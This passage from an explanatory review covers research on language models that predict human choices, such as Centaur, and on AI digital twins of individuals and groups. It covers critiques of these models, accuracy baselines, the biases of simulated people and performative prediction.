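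Centaur's size mattered little for familiar experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen smaller models on Centaur's training data. With enough new trainable parameters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the behaviour of new participants as well as their reproduction of Centaur did. Fine-tuning improved the scores about ten times as much as making the model larger did. Adding participants helped less and less.

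The scores of eight comparable models differed by only 0.028 on familiar experiments, but by 0.244 on 18 experiments from outside the training data, where the larger models did better. On these new experiments, only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning. Oh and Gobet conclude that these models are limited mainly by the range of experiments in their training, and that scores on familiar experiments may be close to the best achievable. They can't rule out that a different training method would extract more from the same data.

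Psych-101 also doesn't follow individuals from one experiment to another, so researchers can't use it to test whether a person's choices between gambles help to predict their memory errors or patience. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that most participants come from rich Western countries and that the data leave out information such as age and personality.

### Following a person and running free

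All the scores so far come from next-choice prediction. The model receives a real participant's choices and results, predicts the next choice, and then receives the participant's actual choice before predicting another. In free generation, the model's own choice goes into the record instead, and the experiment continues from that choice. Researchers who want to try out an experiment on simulated participants need free generation, because they have no real participant's choices to give the model.

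Namazova and colleagues explain the difference with two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap without warning after 50 of the 100 plays. A participant might play the first machine 55 times, realise that the odds have changed, and play the second for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the participant's last 99 choices, missing only the switch. If the model runs freely, it stays with the machine it starts on and wins about 50 times, while the participant wins about 77 times.

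The model predicts well because it is given the participant's earlier choices, which already reflect what the participant has learned. When it predicts the 57th choice, the record already shows that the participant has switched options. Earlier choices also reveal what sort of person is choosing. If each commuter always takes the train or always takes the bus, one past journey is enough to predict the rest.

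Scoring a model on its next-choice predictions also obscures the effect of its mistakes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance on every play of doing something that no person would do. This hardly affects its score, because the record continues with the participant's real choice. When the model generates a whole session, the odd choice stays in the record and can lead to more odd choices. About 63% of sessions with 100 choices would contain at least one such choice (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

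Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate its own choices on three tasks. For the slot machines, they compared its choices with sessions generated by a simple learning model, like the one with a learning rate and a β in the first section, rather than with real people. Centaur predicted those sessions better than Llama did, but the sessions Llama generated resembled them more closely. Centaur's own choices responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end.

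The second task tests whether people explore more when they have time to use what they learn. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, and participants then get either one or six free plays. People given six are more likely to try the machine that seems worse, in case it turns out to be better. Centaur predicted participants' choices about as well as the specialised model did, but when it played the task itself, it did not explore more with six free plays. Unlike people, it also did not choose the better machine more often as the free plays went on. The first two tasks resemble ones in Centaur's training data. The third, a card-sorting test, wasn't in the training data. Centaur predicted people's choices on it less well than the specialised model did, and made many more errors than people when it ran freely.

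Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur run freely, with better results. In the exploration task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and they estimated that it explored to a similar degree. In another task, where some people learn only from rewards, some plan ahead, and others mix the two, Centaur's sessions showed the same spread of strategies. For the exploration task, Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed from play to play. A simulation can match people's average total even if its choices change over a session in a way that no person's would. Such a simulation might be good enough for budgeting participants' bonuses, but not for testing a theory of exploration.

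Science (2025) reported other critics' objection that Centaur could recall far more digits and respond much faster than people can.

### Taking the instructions away

A model may predict well without using the information that people use. For example, someone who notices that a participant tends to alternate between two keys can predict the next key without knowing what the experiment is about. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested for such shortcuts on the four tasks where Centaur best fitted people's choices. In one version they deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial. In another they deleted everything except the sequence of keys pressed. In a third they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, whatever else the text said.

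Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, both without the instructions and when the false instruction told it to output J. With only the sequence of keys, it beat them on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns. But they also found that it did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of the information they removed.

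In this experiment, Liu and Ding instructed Centaur to output J and measured how well it predicted people's choices, whether or not those choices were correct. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gave a misleading account, reporting that Centaur was told to choose option A and went on choosing the correct answers.

The false instruction isn't a clear test of understanding. After the order to output J, the text showed a participant pressing various keys. A person asked to predict that participant's next key would soon learn to disregard the order, and Centaur was trained to predict participants, not to obey instructions. Deleting the instructions is also a mild change when the rest of the text reveals the task. In one task, participants decide which trees to plant in which garden. The record describes each tree, the garden, the participant's decision and the points that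 planting would have earned, and most readers could work out the task from that.

Oh and Gobet removed the information in smaller steps, using eight of their own fine-tuned models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each step. Lower scores are better, and guessing on a two-option task scores 0.69. A model that scored 0.44 on such a task with the full text and 0.48 without the instructions, for example, would keep 84% of its advantage, since (0.69 − 0.48) / (0.69 − 0.44) = 0.84. Their models also kept 84% on average when the instructions were missing. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", the models did worse than guessing.

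The sequence of keys alone therefore isn't enough in most experiments, although it may be in a few. But the size of the drop probably exaggerates how much the models depend on the details. A model that only lacked information could still do as well as guessing by giving every option the same probability. To do worse, it has to put too much probability on the wrong options, which suggests that the unfamiliar wording both removed information and distorted the models' predictions.

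Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, in which the trials are independent. It did change them in a task about waiting for money, in which each offer depends on the previous answer. The models had learned when order matters, at least in these two tasks. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut theory, but it doesn't show that the models process the information as people do.

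### Conditions outside the training data

*Snake Oil or Panacea?* (2026), a study in *Behavioral Sciences*, examined the problem of shortcuts that stop working in a method related to Centaur's. A language model first turns the description of a situation into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. A regression then learns to predict people's responses from those numbers. The tasks ranged from judging how severe a disease is to making medical decisions.

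The method predicted well when the test cases came from the same conditions as the training cases. Under new conditions it could fail badly, and it sometimes reversed the true relationship. Suppose people rate an illness as more severe the longer it lasts, and the training data cover illnesses of one to five days. A regression could fit these ratings through an accident of how the embeddings represent the five descriptions, so it might not rate a 30-day illness as more severe than a three-day one. Held-out ratings would not reveal the problem if they covered only those five durations.

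The study did not test Centaur, and fine-tuning changes a language model in ways that a regression on its embeddings does not. Centaur's good results with magic carpets and a third slot machine are some evidence that it can handle modest changes. The logic questions and the card-sorting test suggest that it can fail when the changes are larger.

In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested whether Centaur could transfer to tasks more complex than any in Psych-101. They used nine published studies in which programmers read code and answered questions about it, such as what it would output or how readable it was. Centaur predicted the answers better than Llama in seven of the nine studies, with an average score of 1.63 compared with Llama's 1.85 (lower is better).

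The improvement was mostly small, and about half of the answers came from a single study in which people rated how readable code was. Some of the improvement also came from the format of the answers. In many of the studies, the answers were single characters, as in most of Centaur's training data, and Centaur was much better than Llama at predicting this format even when the researchers removed all other information. But Centaur's predictions also improved more than Llama's with the code and the task descriptions, and relied less on people's earlier answers. We would expect the opposite if its whole advantage came from copying those answers.

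In the study where Centaur did slightly worse than Llama, people compared pieces of code that included patterns known to mislead readers. Llama made better use of the code in all three studies of such patterns. This is a notable weakness in Centaur, because a model of human cognition should be especially good at predicting where people go wrong. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that training on similar tasks might fix it.

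### Prediction without a theory

A model could pass all these tests and still explain little about how people think. Van Rooij and Guest compare predictive models with tide tables in the article that repeats their claimed proof of intractability. A tide table can correctly give the times of high water for months ahead, which is useful to sailors, but it doesn't mention the moon or explain why there are tides. Someone who had only the table could not work out how a barrier across the harbour would change the tides.

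Orr and colleagues make a similar argument in more detail. They think that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, such as a memory that fades or a limit on attention, and that these mechanisms also rule out some patterns of behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, or to recall an event more easily the longer ago it happened. They argue that Centaur's makers could just as easily train a model on data with these patterns, because the method can fit almost any regularity. They therefore call Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

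Binz and colleagues tested whether Centaur could predict behaviour that isn't human. In a game that required guessing what another player would do, it was right 64% of the time about people but only 35% of the time about an artificial player, and human participants had shown the same pattern. This shows that training on human data made Centaur specific to humans, but it doesn't address Orr and colleagues' objection that the same method would have worked equally well on data from creatures with completely different minds.

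Their objection that Centaur has too many parameters is less convincing. They calculate that it has 7,000 for every choice in its training data, but fine-tuning added only about 105 million adjustable parameters, or roughly ten for each choice. Centaur also predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data, which it could not have done by merely memorising other people's choices.

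They make a better point about the written versions of the experiments. Many of the original experiments used pictures or required quick responses, and nobody has given the written versions to human participants. In a go/no-go task, for example, people have to press a key for some signals and stop themselves for others. Much of the difficulty is in stopping in time, and this may disappear when people can read a description of the task at leisure. Centaur therefore predicts what people did in the original experiment from a written version in which they might have behaved differently.

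Some of the evidence for a deeper resemblance came from brain scans. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain activity in 94 people making choices better than Llama's did. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that a model and a person may show similar patterns just because they are doing the same task. They found that models with no fine-tuning for the task could also reach high similarity. Other language models, given only a description of how the task worked, also came close to Centaur in predicting the choices. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that two systems work in the same way because their results match.

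Centaur's makers describe it as domain-general, meaning that one model covers many kinds of task. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), from the group behind *Not Even Wrong*, also challenge this claim in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*. They imagine a demon that can describe any task perfectly, including the procedure used to carry it out. The demon finds that Centaur does the same task in all 160 experiments. Each time, Centaur reads the beginning of a different story about someone in an experiment, predicts the next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

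This description is accurate but very coarse. We could also say that a person taking part in 160 experiments on a computer does one task, which is to look at a screen and press a key. Orr and colleagues would reply that the person uses different mental procedures for different experiments. Centaur might do so too, since the same network can carry out different calculations for different texts. We can't tell from the demon's description whether it does, because that description leaves out what happens inside the network. Binz and colleagues have proposed examining the model's internals in future work.

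### Finding theories with Centaur

A model that doesn't explain behaviour can still help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts of different reliability had rated each product as good or bad. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in words, to read the choices and suggest how people made them. It suggested, among other things, that people pick the product with more good ratings and break ties using the most reliable expert's rating.

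The researchers turned this suggestion into a small model and compared it with others by the Akaike information criterion, a measure of poor fit that penalises extra parameters, so lower scores are better. The small model scored 181.7, better than the three strategies in the original study but far worse than Centaur's 72.5, which showed that it was missing a pattern in the choices. In the choices that only Centaur had predicted well, people had always picked the product with fewer good ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. The researchers then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new model scored 71.7, so it fits as well as Centaur while being simple enough for a person to read.

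Binz, Rmus and colleagues later automated this procedure in *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025). On the same kind of task, their program found readable models that predicted people about as well as the randomness in human choices allows. Oh and Gobet recommend using their small models similarly, to estimate how much of people's behaviour in a familiar experiment is predictable and so how much is left for a theory to explain.

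In these studies, Centaur's predictions pointed to patterns in real people's choices. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) instead used Centaur in place of human participants throughout the search for theories. AI agents proposed theories of how people choose between two products and designed experiments to tell the theories apart. The search started from two well-known theories and ran for 25 rounds. After each round, the program rewrote the theory that had done worse.

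They then tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with real people. In the better of the two final theories, people check the ratings in order of reliability, stop if one difference stands out from the others, and otherwise weigh all the ratings. Its predictions of how often people would choose each product were typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for the two starting theories. Theories that the same program had found using real participants were off by about 13 points, but they had an advantage because the search had used the same ten experiments.

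This study is the closest thing to a reply from Centaur's makers, several of whom took part in it. Live Science had asked the team behind the Nature article about Liu and Ding's results but had received no response when it published. Younes Strittmatter, one of the critics who ran Centaur freely, is also a co-author of the study. He and his colleagues accept that Centaur's behaviour differs from people's in places, but argue that a search for theories doesn't need a perfect imitation. Suppose one theory predicts that people will choose the first product 80% of the time, another predicts 30%, and the true figure is 75%. The choices of a simulated participant that picks it 65% of the time will still support the right theory.

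The task also suited Centaur unusually well. It was close to one in the training data, participants never learned whether they had chosen correctly, and each choice was independent of the last, so Centaur's earlier choices could not distort its later ones. As theories improve, their predictions get closer together, and an error of ten points could then make the wrong theory look better. Jagadish and colleagues therefore recommend starting a search with simulated participants and switching to real ones when the theories' predictions become similar or the experiments move too far from the training data.

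## AI simulations of particular people and groups

A digital twin has to answer as one particular person would, whereas Centaur's simulated participants only had to choose as people in general do. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), published twins differ mainly in what data about the person they use and how that data is given to the model.

The most common way to simulate a particular person or group is to put data about them in a language model's prompt, without further training. The prompt might contain a few demographic facts, a paragraph the person wrote about themselves, an interview transcript or hundreds of survey answers.

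Companies already sell simulated people for market research. AI developers could also use them in place of the people who rate a chatbot's answers or try out a new product. The simulations only need to be accurate on average if the developer wants a chatbot that suits the average user, but they need to differ from one another as real users do if the chatbot is meant to adapt to each user.

### A thousand interviews

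Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built the best-known AI simulations of particular people. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

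The study has changed substantially since then, and papers citing it quote figures from different versions. An intermediate version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave only ratios in its abstract. The current version, from November 2026, is Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*.

| Version | What the twin received | Twin agrees with person | Person agrees with own earlier answers | Ratio |
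|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Interview | 68.85% | 81.25% | 85% |
| Intermediate | Interview | not given | not given | 83% |
| Intermediate | Interview and surveys | not given | not given | 86% |
| November 2026 | Interview | 69.4% | 79.5% | 87% |
| November 2026 | Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 79.5% | 92% |

The 85% figure that Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) repeated for policymakers is therefore a ratio. The 2024 twins got 69% of the answers right. For the current version, Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, leaving 150, and replaced GPT-4o with the newer Claude Opus 5.5. They also tried adding each person's survey answers to the prompt, except the one the twin had to predict.

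The current version also compares the twins with a more demanding baseline, which gives everyone the sample's most common answer to each question. This baseline would have been right 59.3% of the time, and twins that received only demographic facts did barely better, at 60.4%. People's own earlier answers were right 79.5% of the time, 20.2 percentage points above the baseline. The best prompted twins beat the baseline by 13.5 points, about two thirds of that gap, which is good evidence that they were picking up differences between individuals.

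The interview contained the answer to about one question in ten. For about four in ten, it gave the twins some basis for an inference. For example, a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. Much of each interview was redundant for this purpose, since deleting a random 80% of it lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Interviews and surveys helped to predict people's other answers, but not their choices in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices differed from people's by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for twins that had only demographic facts and 0.28 for a prediction that everyone would make the average choice. Five games are too few to show that this pattern holds generally.

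Three of the authors have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and another owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### How to score 80% without knowing anyone

Suppose that 80% of people say yes to every item in a survey. A program that answers yes for everyone is right 80% of the time, although its answers contain no information about any individual. If people repeat 90% of their answers two weeks later, the program reaches 89% of the test-retest benchmark (80/90), which is higher than the 2024 twins scored.

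Another program might answer no for 20 people out of 100 and be right about ten of them. It is wrong about the other ten and misses ten more people who did say no, so it is also right 80% of the time. But half of its noes are correct, compared with a fifth under random guessing, and its answers correlate with people's real ones at about 0.38. Accuracy does not distinguish this program from the one that always says yes.

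A correlation can also mislead if researchers calculate it across questions. Suppose that 80% of people say yes to half of the questions, 80% say no to the other half, and a program always gives the popular answer. Its answers will have a correlation of 0.6 with those of someone who gives the popular answer to 80% of each kind of question, even though the program has no information about that person beyond what is popular. If researchers instead compare people on a single question, they will find that the program gives everyone the same answer and so can't tell them apart.

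### New questions for the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, calculated correlations across people. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and beliefs. An earlier evaluation of digital twins made from these answers had reported 72% accuracy, or 88% of the test-retest benchmark. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects ranging from privacy to luxury goods, and asked their twins the same questions.

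Accuracy was scored by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83.

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

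Adding five hundred answers to the prompt hardly improved accuracy over leaving it empty. The answers did help to rank people, since the correlation was higher than with demographic facts alone and was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. The correlation was still weak, at 0.20, so the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, but no configuration had an average correlation above 0.23.

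The twins' average answers were not very accurate either. They differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, and Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of only ten people would be about as accurate.

### Item averages

Weak correlations might only mean that people answer inconsistently. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this by splitting each answer into the average answer to that item and the person's deviation from it. If the average is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 and someone answers 70, the deviation is 10. Participants in Twin-2K-500 had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their deviations persisted, while the other 39% was noise that no model could predict.

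Of the persistent part's 61 percentage points, 55 were specific to a person and a question, such as someone liking jazz more than most people do and coriander less. The other 6 came from some people giving higher answers than others to almost everything. The twins recovered about a tenth of the specific part, whereas the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

Ahn and colleagues also compared language models with the average answer in four datasets, including Peng and colleagues' studies. The average answer was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. It can't replace a model for most purposes, because a researcher with a new question has no answers to average yet. But the comparison shows that high accuracy is not evidence of knowledge about individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality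 scores that models predicted from people's writing, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

Some commercial claims are hard to assess without a baseline. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) reports a state-of-the-art score of 0.775 for a system that the company Semilattice built to simulate shopkeepers. The score uses the same distance measure as Peng and colleagues' accuracy, and on their questions the average answer alone scores 0.769. The two sets of questions are different, so these numbers don't show which method is better. We can't tell how good 0.775 is until we know what the average answer would score on the shopkeepers' questions.

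A developer who relied on twins that mostly reproduce averages would miss dissatisfied users. Suppose 80% of users prefer short answers and 20% prefer long ones, but all of their twins choose short answers. A chatbot trained on the twins' choices would give everyone short answers, and a test with the same twins would show no dissatisfied users.

### Why Park's twins did better

Park and colleagues' twins beat guessing the most common answer by 13.5 points, so they weren't just reproducing averages. This was most likely because their prompts contained more relevant information than Peng and colleagues' prompts did. To predict one answer from the General Social Survey, a twin could use the person's other answers from the same survey, and a person's answer to one question about religion is good evidence of their answer to the next. Peng and colleagues often asked about subjects that had little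 to do with the earlier questions.

Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern within Twin-2K-500. On ten questions about support for government policies, about 56 percentage points of the variation in deviations were persistent and specific to the question, and the twins recovered 13.4 of them. On 29 other questions, the twins recovered 0.4 of about 50.

Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the records used to build the twins. It explained 15% of the variation in deviations in Twin-2K-500, while the twins explained 5%. The records therefore contained useful information that the language model did not use, although the regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question.

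Training a language model on other people's answers gives it the same advantage. When Park and colleagues did this with a smaller model, its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best result in their study. But they trained and tested it on the same questions, with different people. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on 170 experiments. It explained 7.6% of the variation in deviations in those experiments, but only 0.7% in 40 new ones, where an untrained model explained 1.8%. Fine-tuning seems to help much more with familiar questions than with new ones, which are the questions a twin is needed for.

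The training that makes language models helpful may also make them worse at imitating people. *Synthetic Personalities* describes results from Psych-201, a benchmark of human behaviour, in which this training made models resemble people less across model families. Dahiya likewise argues that models become worse simulators as they become better assistants, because they answer as one agreeable average person.

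### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which their twins differed from people:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with an empty prompt than to those of the people they represented.
- Stereotyping: the answers were closer still to those of twins that had only demographic facts.
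- Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- Ideological bias: the twins were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts were, and more favourable to technology.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins knew facts that people didn't, and made fewer of the usual errors of judgement.

Because the twins are biased towards technology, a company that asked them about an AI product would probably get too favourable an answer. They were more willing than real people to accept hiring by algorithm and found online advertising less intrusive. Hyper-rational twins would also be poor test users for an AI tutor, because they would understand explanations that confuse real students.

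Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, several of them from Peng and colleagues' list. Building the twins from interviews and surveys as well as demographic facts typically cut each distortion by about half, and these twins resembled the person they simulated more than they resembled a generic model. None of the distortions disappeared, and hyper-rationality in the economic games didn't shrink at all.

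One of the eight was exaggerating the effects of experiments. Twins given only demographic facts typically overstated the difference between two conditions by a factor of 8.2, and the best twins by a factor of 4.9. The number of people needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. A developer who used the best twins to plan a study of whether a warning label works would therefore recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed (4.9² ≈ 24).

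### Twins that meet

Some dating and networking services already let people's AI twins talk to each other before the people meet. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, using recordings of video calls between strangers who afterwards rated how much they liked each other. The researchers built twins of 710 people from their other calls and had the twins of 355 pairs hold a first conversation.

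A language model given the simulated conversations predicted how much the real pairs liked each other with a correlation of 0.28, only slightly below the 0.32 it reached with the real conversations. The correlation disappeared when Ye and colleagues gave it a different pair's conversation, so the simulated conversations contained information about the particular pair. A statistical model that used questionnaires and each person's past ratings, but no conversations, reached 0.33.

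The twins were worse at judging on their owners' behalf. Their ratings identified which of two people had liked the other more in only 53% to 54% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They also rated their partners about 4.4 out of 7 on average, while people gave 6.0.

Ye and colleagues then trained the twins to talk more like the people they simulated, and this made the predictions worse. In about 70% of the conversations between retrained twins, at least one twin repeated a whole sentence, which the real people never did. Developers who want realistic test users for a chatbot could easily make the same mistake, because they can notice a convincing voice much more easily than bad judgement.

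### Groups

People who study groups may not need each twin to be right if the errors cancel out. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues examined this in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player can gain by not cooperating while others do. They repeated an experiment in which about 600 people were placed in a network and chose each round whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or none. Two neighbours who both cooperated got 7 points each. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 10. If neither did, both got nothing.

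The researchers replaced the human players with language models. They tried nine models and kept the one whose overall cooperation level was closest to people's, so some of the agreement between the model and people comes from this selection. With that model, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people. On a regular grid, the simulated players cooperated in 29% of rounds on average, and people in 37%.

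The simulated players were also too much alike. On the grid, their individual rates of cooperation had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for people. The gap was small on a less regular network (15 compared with 16). The simulated players responded differently than people did to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of them with players who chose at random improved the match in some respects but did not correct how the others responded.

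Errors in how simulated people respond to each other may not matter until someone intervenes. For example, people in two hypothetical towns cooperate 30% of the time. In the first town, they do so whatever others do. In the second, each person's cooperation rate is 10% plus two thirds of the rate among those around them, which also settles at 30%. If AI agents that always cooperate replace a fifth of the people in each town, the remaining people in the first town still cooperate 30% of the time, but those in the second rise to 50%, because 0.1 + ⅔ × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.5. A simulation with the wrong rule could therefore match a town's cooperation rate exactly before the agents arrived and still be badly wrong about their effect.

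### Too human to model

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, object to such simulations for a different reason. A model is supposed to simplify so that researchers can see why something happens, and agents that talk like people may be too detailed for that. They identified five dilemmas by thinking through how someone would build a simulation from language models.

In a simulated society whose agents talk to each other, it is unclear how much talk belongs in each step of the model, because a conversation takes minutes while a step may represent a month. The researcher may also have to intervene when agents wander off the subject, which makes their behaviour less spontaneous. Adding rules to keep them on it makes their conversation less natural. Agents should stay in character, yet also change as real people do. Finally, if the society develops an interesting pattern,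 the cause could be anywhere in thousands of lines of dialogue.

These are good reasons to prefer models like Schelling's model of segregation for explanation. They matter less for prediction, which researchers can check against similar cases. Zeng and colleagues argue from a thought experiment, so they don't show how often the dilemmas spoil real projects. But their description of language-model agents as more realistic than rule-based ones yet recognisably not human fits the results from the Prisoner's Dilemma. A simulation built from such agents could be as hard to understand as a real society and still contain a model's errors.

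Researchers can make the agents' decisions easier to inspect by splitting each one into steps. In *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model summarise a participant's personality without seeing the task, then describe how that personality would react to the situation, and then choose. This method matched the published results of two sets of well-known psychology experiments better than longer descriptions of the participants did.

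Deng and colleagues aimed only to match group results such as averages and the share of people making each choice. Well-known experiments are also a weak test, because a language model may have been trained on descriptions of them. For example, Peng and colleagues' twins tended to stick with a default option, as people do, in a classic experiment but not in a new one designed to test the same tendency.

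### Correcting twins with real people

A researcher who has real answers from some people can use them to correct estimates from digital twins. Suppose 70% of the answers from a large group of twins are yes when the question is whether they would use a new AI assistant. The researcher asks 100 real people, and 60% say yes, compared with 68% of their twins. The twins overstate the figure by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 8 = 62%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. More refined versions give the twins' answers less weight when they are less informative.

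The correction removes the twins' average bias, but the estimate is more precise than one from the 100 people alone only if the twins' answers correlate with those of the people they simulate. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, use this condition to define when twins can replace part of a human sample. Even with unlimited twins, the variance of an estimated average falls by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between twins and people. With Peng and colleagues' average correlation of 0.20, the maximum reduction is 4%, so 960 people plus unlimited twins would give as precise an estimate as 1,000 people alone. Halving the number of people would require a correlation of about 0.71.

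Wang and colleagues applied this test to 12 behavioural experiments in Twin-2K-500. For experiments that compare two conditions, they calculated the correlation within each condition, because a twin can reproduce the difference between conditions without predicting who differs from the average. The median correlation was 0.028, which means that using twins would reduce the number of participants needed by less than one in a thousand.

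How well the twins reproduced the overall effect was a poor guide to these savings. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects people, responses to the two wordings differed by 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins, a fairly good match, but the correlation was only 0.003. The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins' overall effect had the wrong sign. Even that was too low to make up for a 10% shortfall in a study's intended number of participants, which requires a correlation above 0.32 (√0.1).

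Twins also cost money to build, because each one starts with a real person. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, and they recommend such twins mainly for researchers who expect to use them for many purposes.

Twins that predict individuals badly can still be used to learn how answers to different questions are related, as Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) do in *SYN-DIGITS*. Suppose that twins rate a new science-fiction film too highly, but those that give older science-fiction films high ratings rate it two stars higher than those that don't. Their method ignores the inflated ratings, keeps the relationship, and applies it to real people's ratings of the older films to predict how they would rate the new one.

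They tested the method on 500 users of a film-rating website, predicting each film's ratings without using any real ratings of it. The twins' own predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with the real ratings. Adding users' ratings of the other films to the prompts raised this to 0.41, while using the same ratings in the new method raised it to 0.52. A developer could use the method to estimate which users will like a new feature from their reactions to existing ones.

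The method relies on twins' answers to different questions correlating much as people's do. Park and colleagues found that twins' answers correlate more strongly. The average correlation between pairs of survey questions was 0.12 for people, 0.21 for their best prompted twins and 0.36 for twins given only demographic facts. Political attitudes may therefore be harder to correct in this way than tastes in films, and a developer would need some answers from real people to find out.

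## How people change when models are used on them

Studies of digital twins compare a twin's answer with the answer of a person who hasn't seen it. Once a model is in use, people often see its predictions or get different treatment from companies because of them, and they may behave differently as a result. Using a model can therefore make its predictions wrong, or make them right when they otherwise wouldn't have been.

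### Moving targets

The philosopher Ian Hacking (2006) argued in *Kinds of People* that people are "moving targets" for the sciences that study them. Experts define a kind of person, the people they classify change in response, and the definition no longer fits. Hacking called this the looping effect. One of his examples in *Making Up People*, a London Review of Books essay, is multiple personality. When psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17.

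Feedback can also keep a category stable, as Laimann (2020) points out in *Capricious Kinds*. Suppose a school labels a pupil weak at mathematics and the pupil stops trying. The label stays accurate, and the school may conclude that it was right all along. Tsou (2025), who examines Hacking's claim critically, gives the example of people with depression who come to express it as guilt. How people express a condition could change like this even if the condition stayed the same.

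Economists have a similar problem. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation in past data may break down once a government bases its policy on it. Suppose that people expect inflation of 2%, and that

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

In years when inflation happened to reach 4%, unemployment was 4% instead of the usual 5%. A government that fitted a line to these records might aim for 4% inflation permanently. People would soon expect 4% inflation and bargain for higher wages, and unemployment would go back to 5%.

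A fixed model that took people's expectations as an input could still predict the result of this policy. Lucas advised modelling the things that stay constant when policy changes, such as people's preferences. That advice would not have helped much with multiple personality, because nobody in 1970 could have listed the symptoms that patients would later develop.

### Predictions that change outcomes

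Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized the problem mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Machine learning usually assumes that data come from one distribution D, whatever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), the distribution that results when people use a model with parameters θ. A model's performative risk is its average error on D(θ), so changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. Developers normally respond to changing data by retraining, choosing the next θ to minimise error on the data the last θ produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produced gives the same model.

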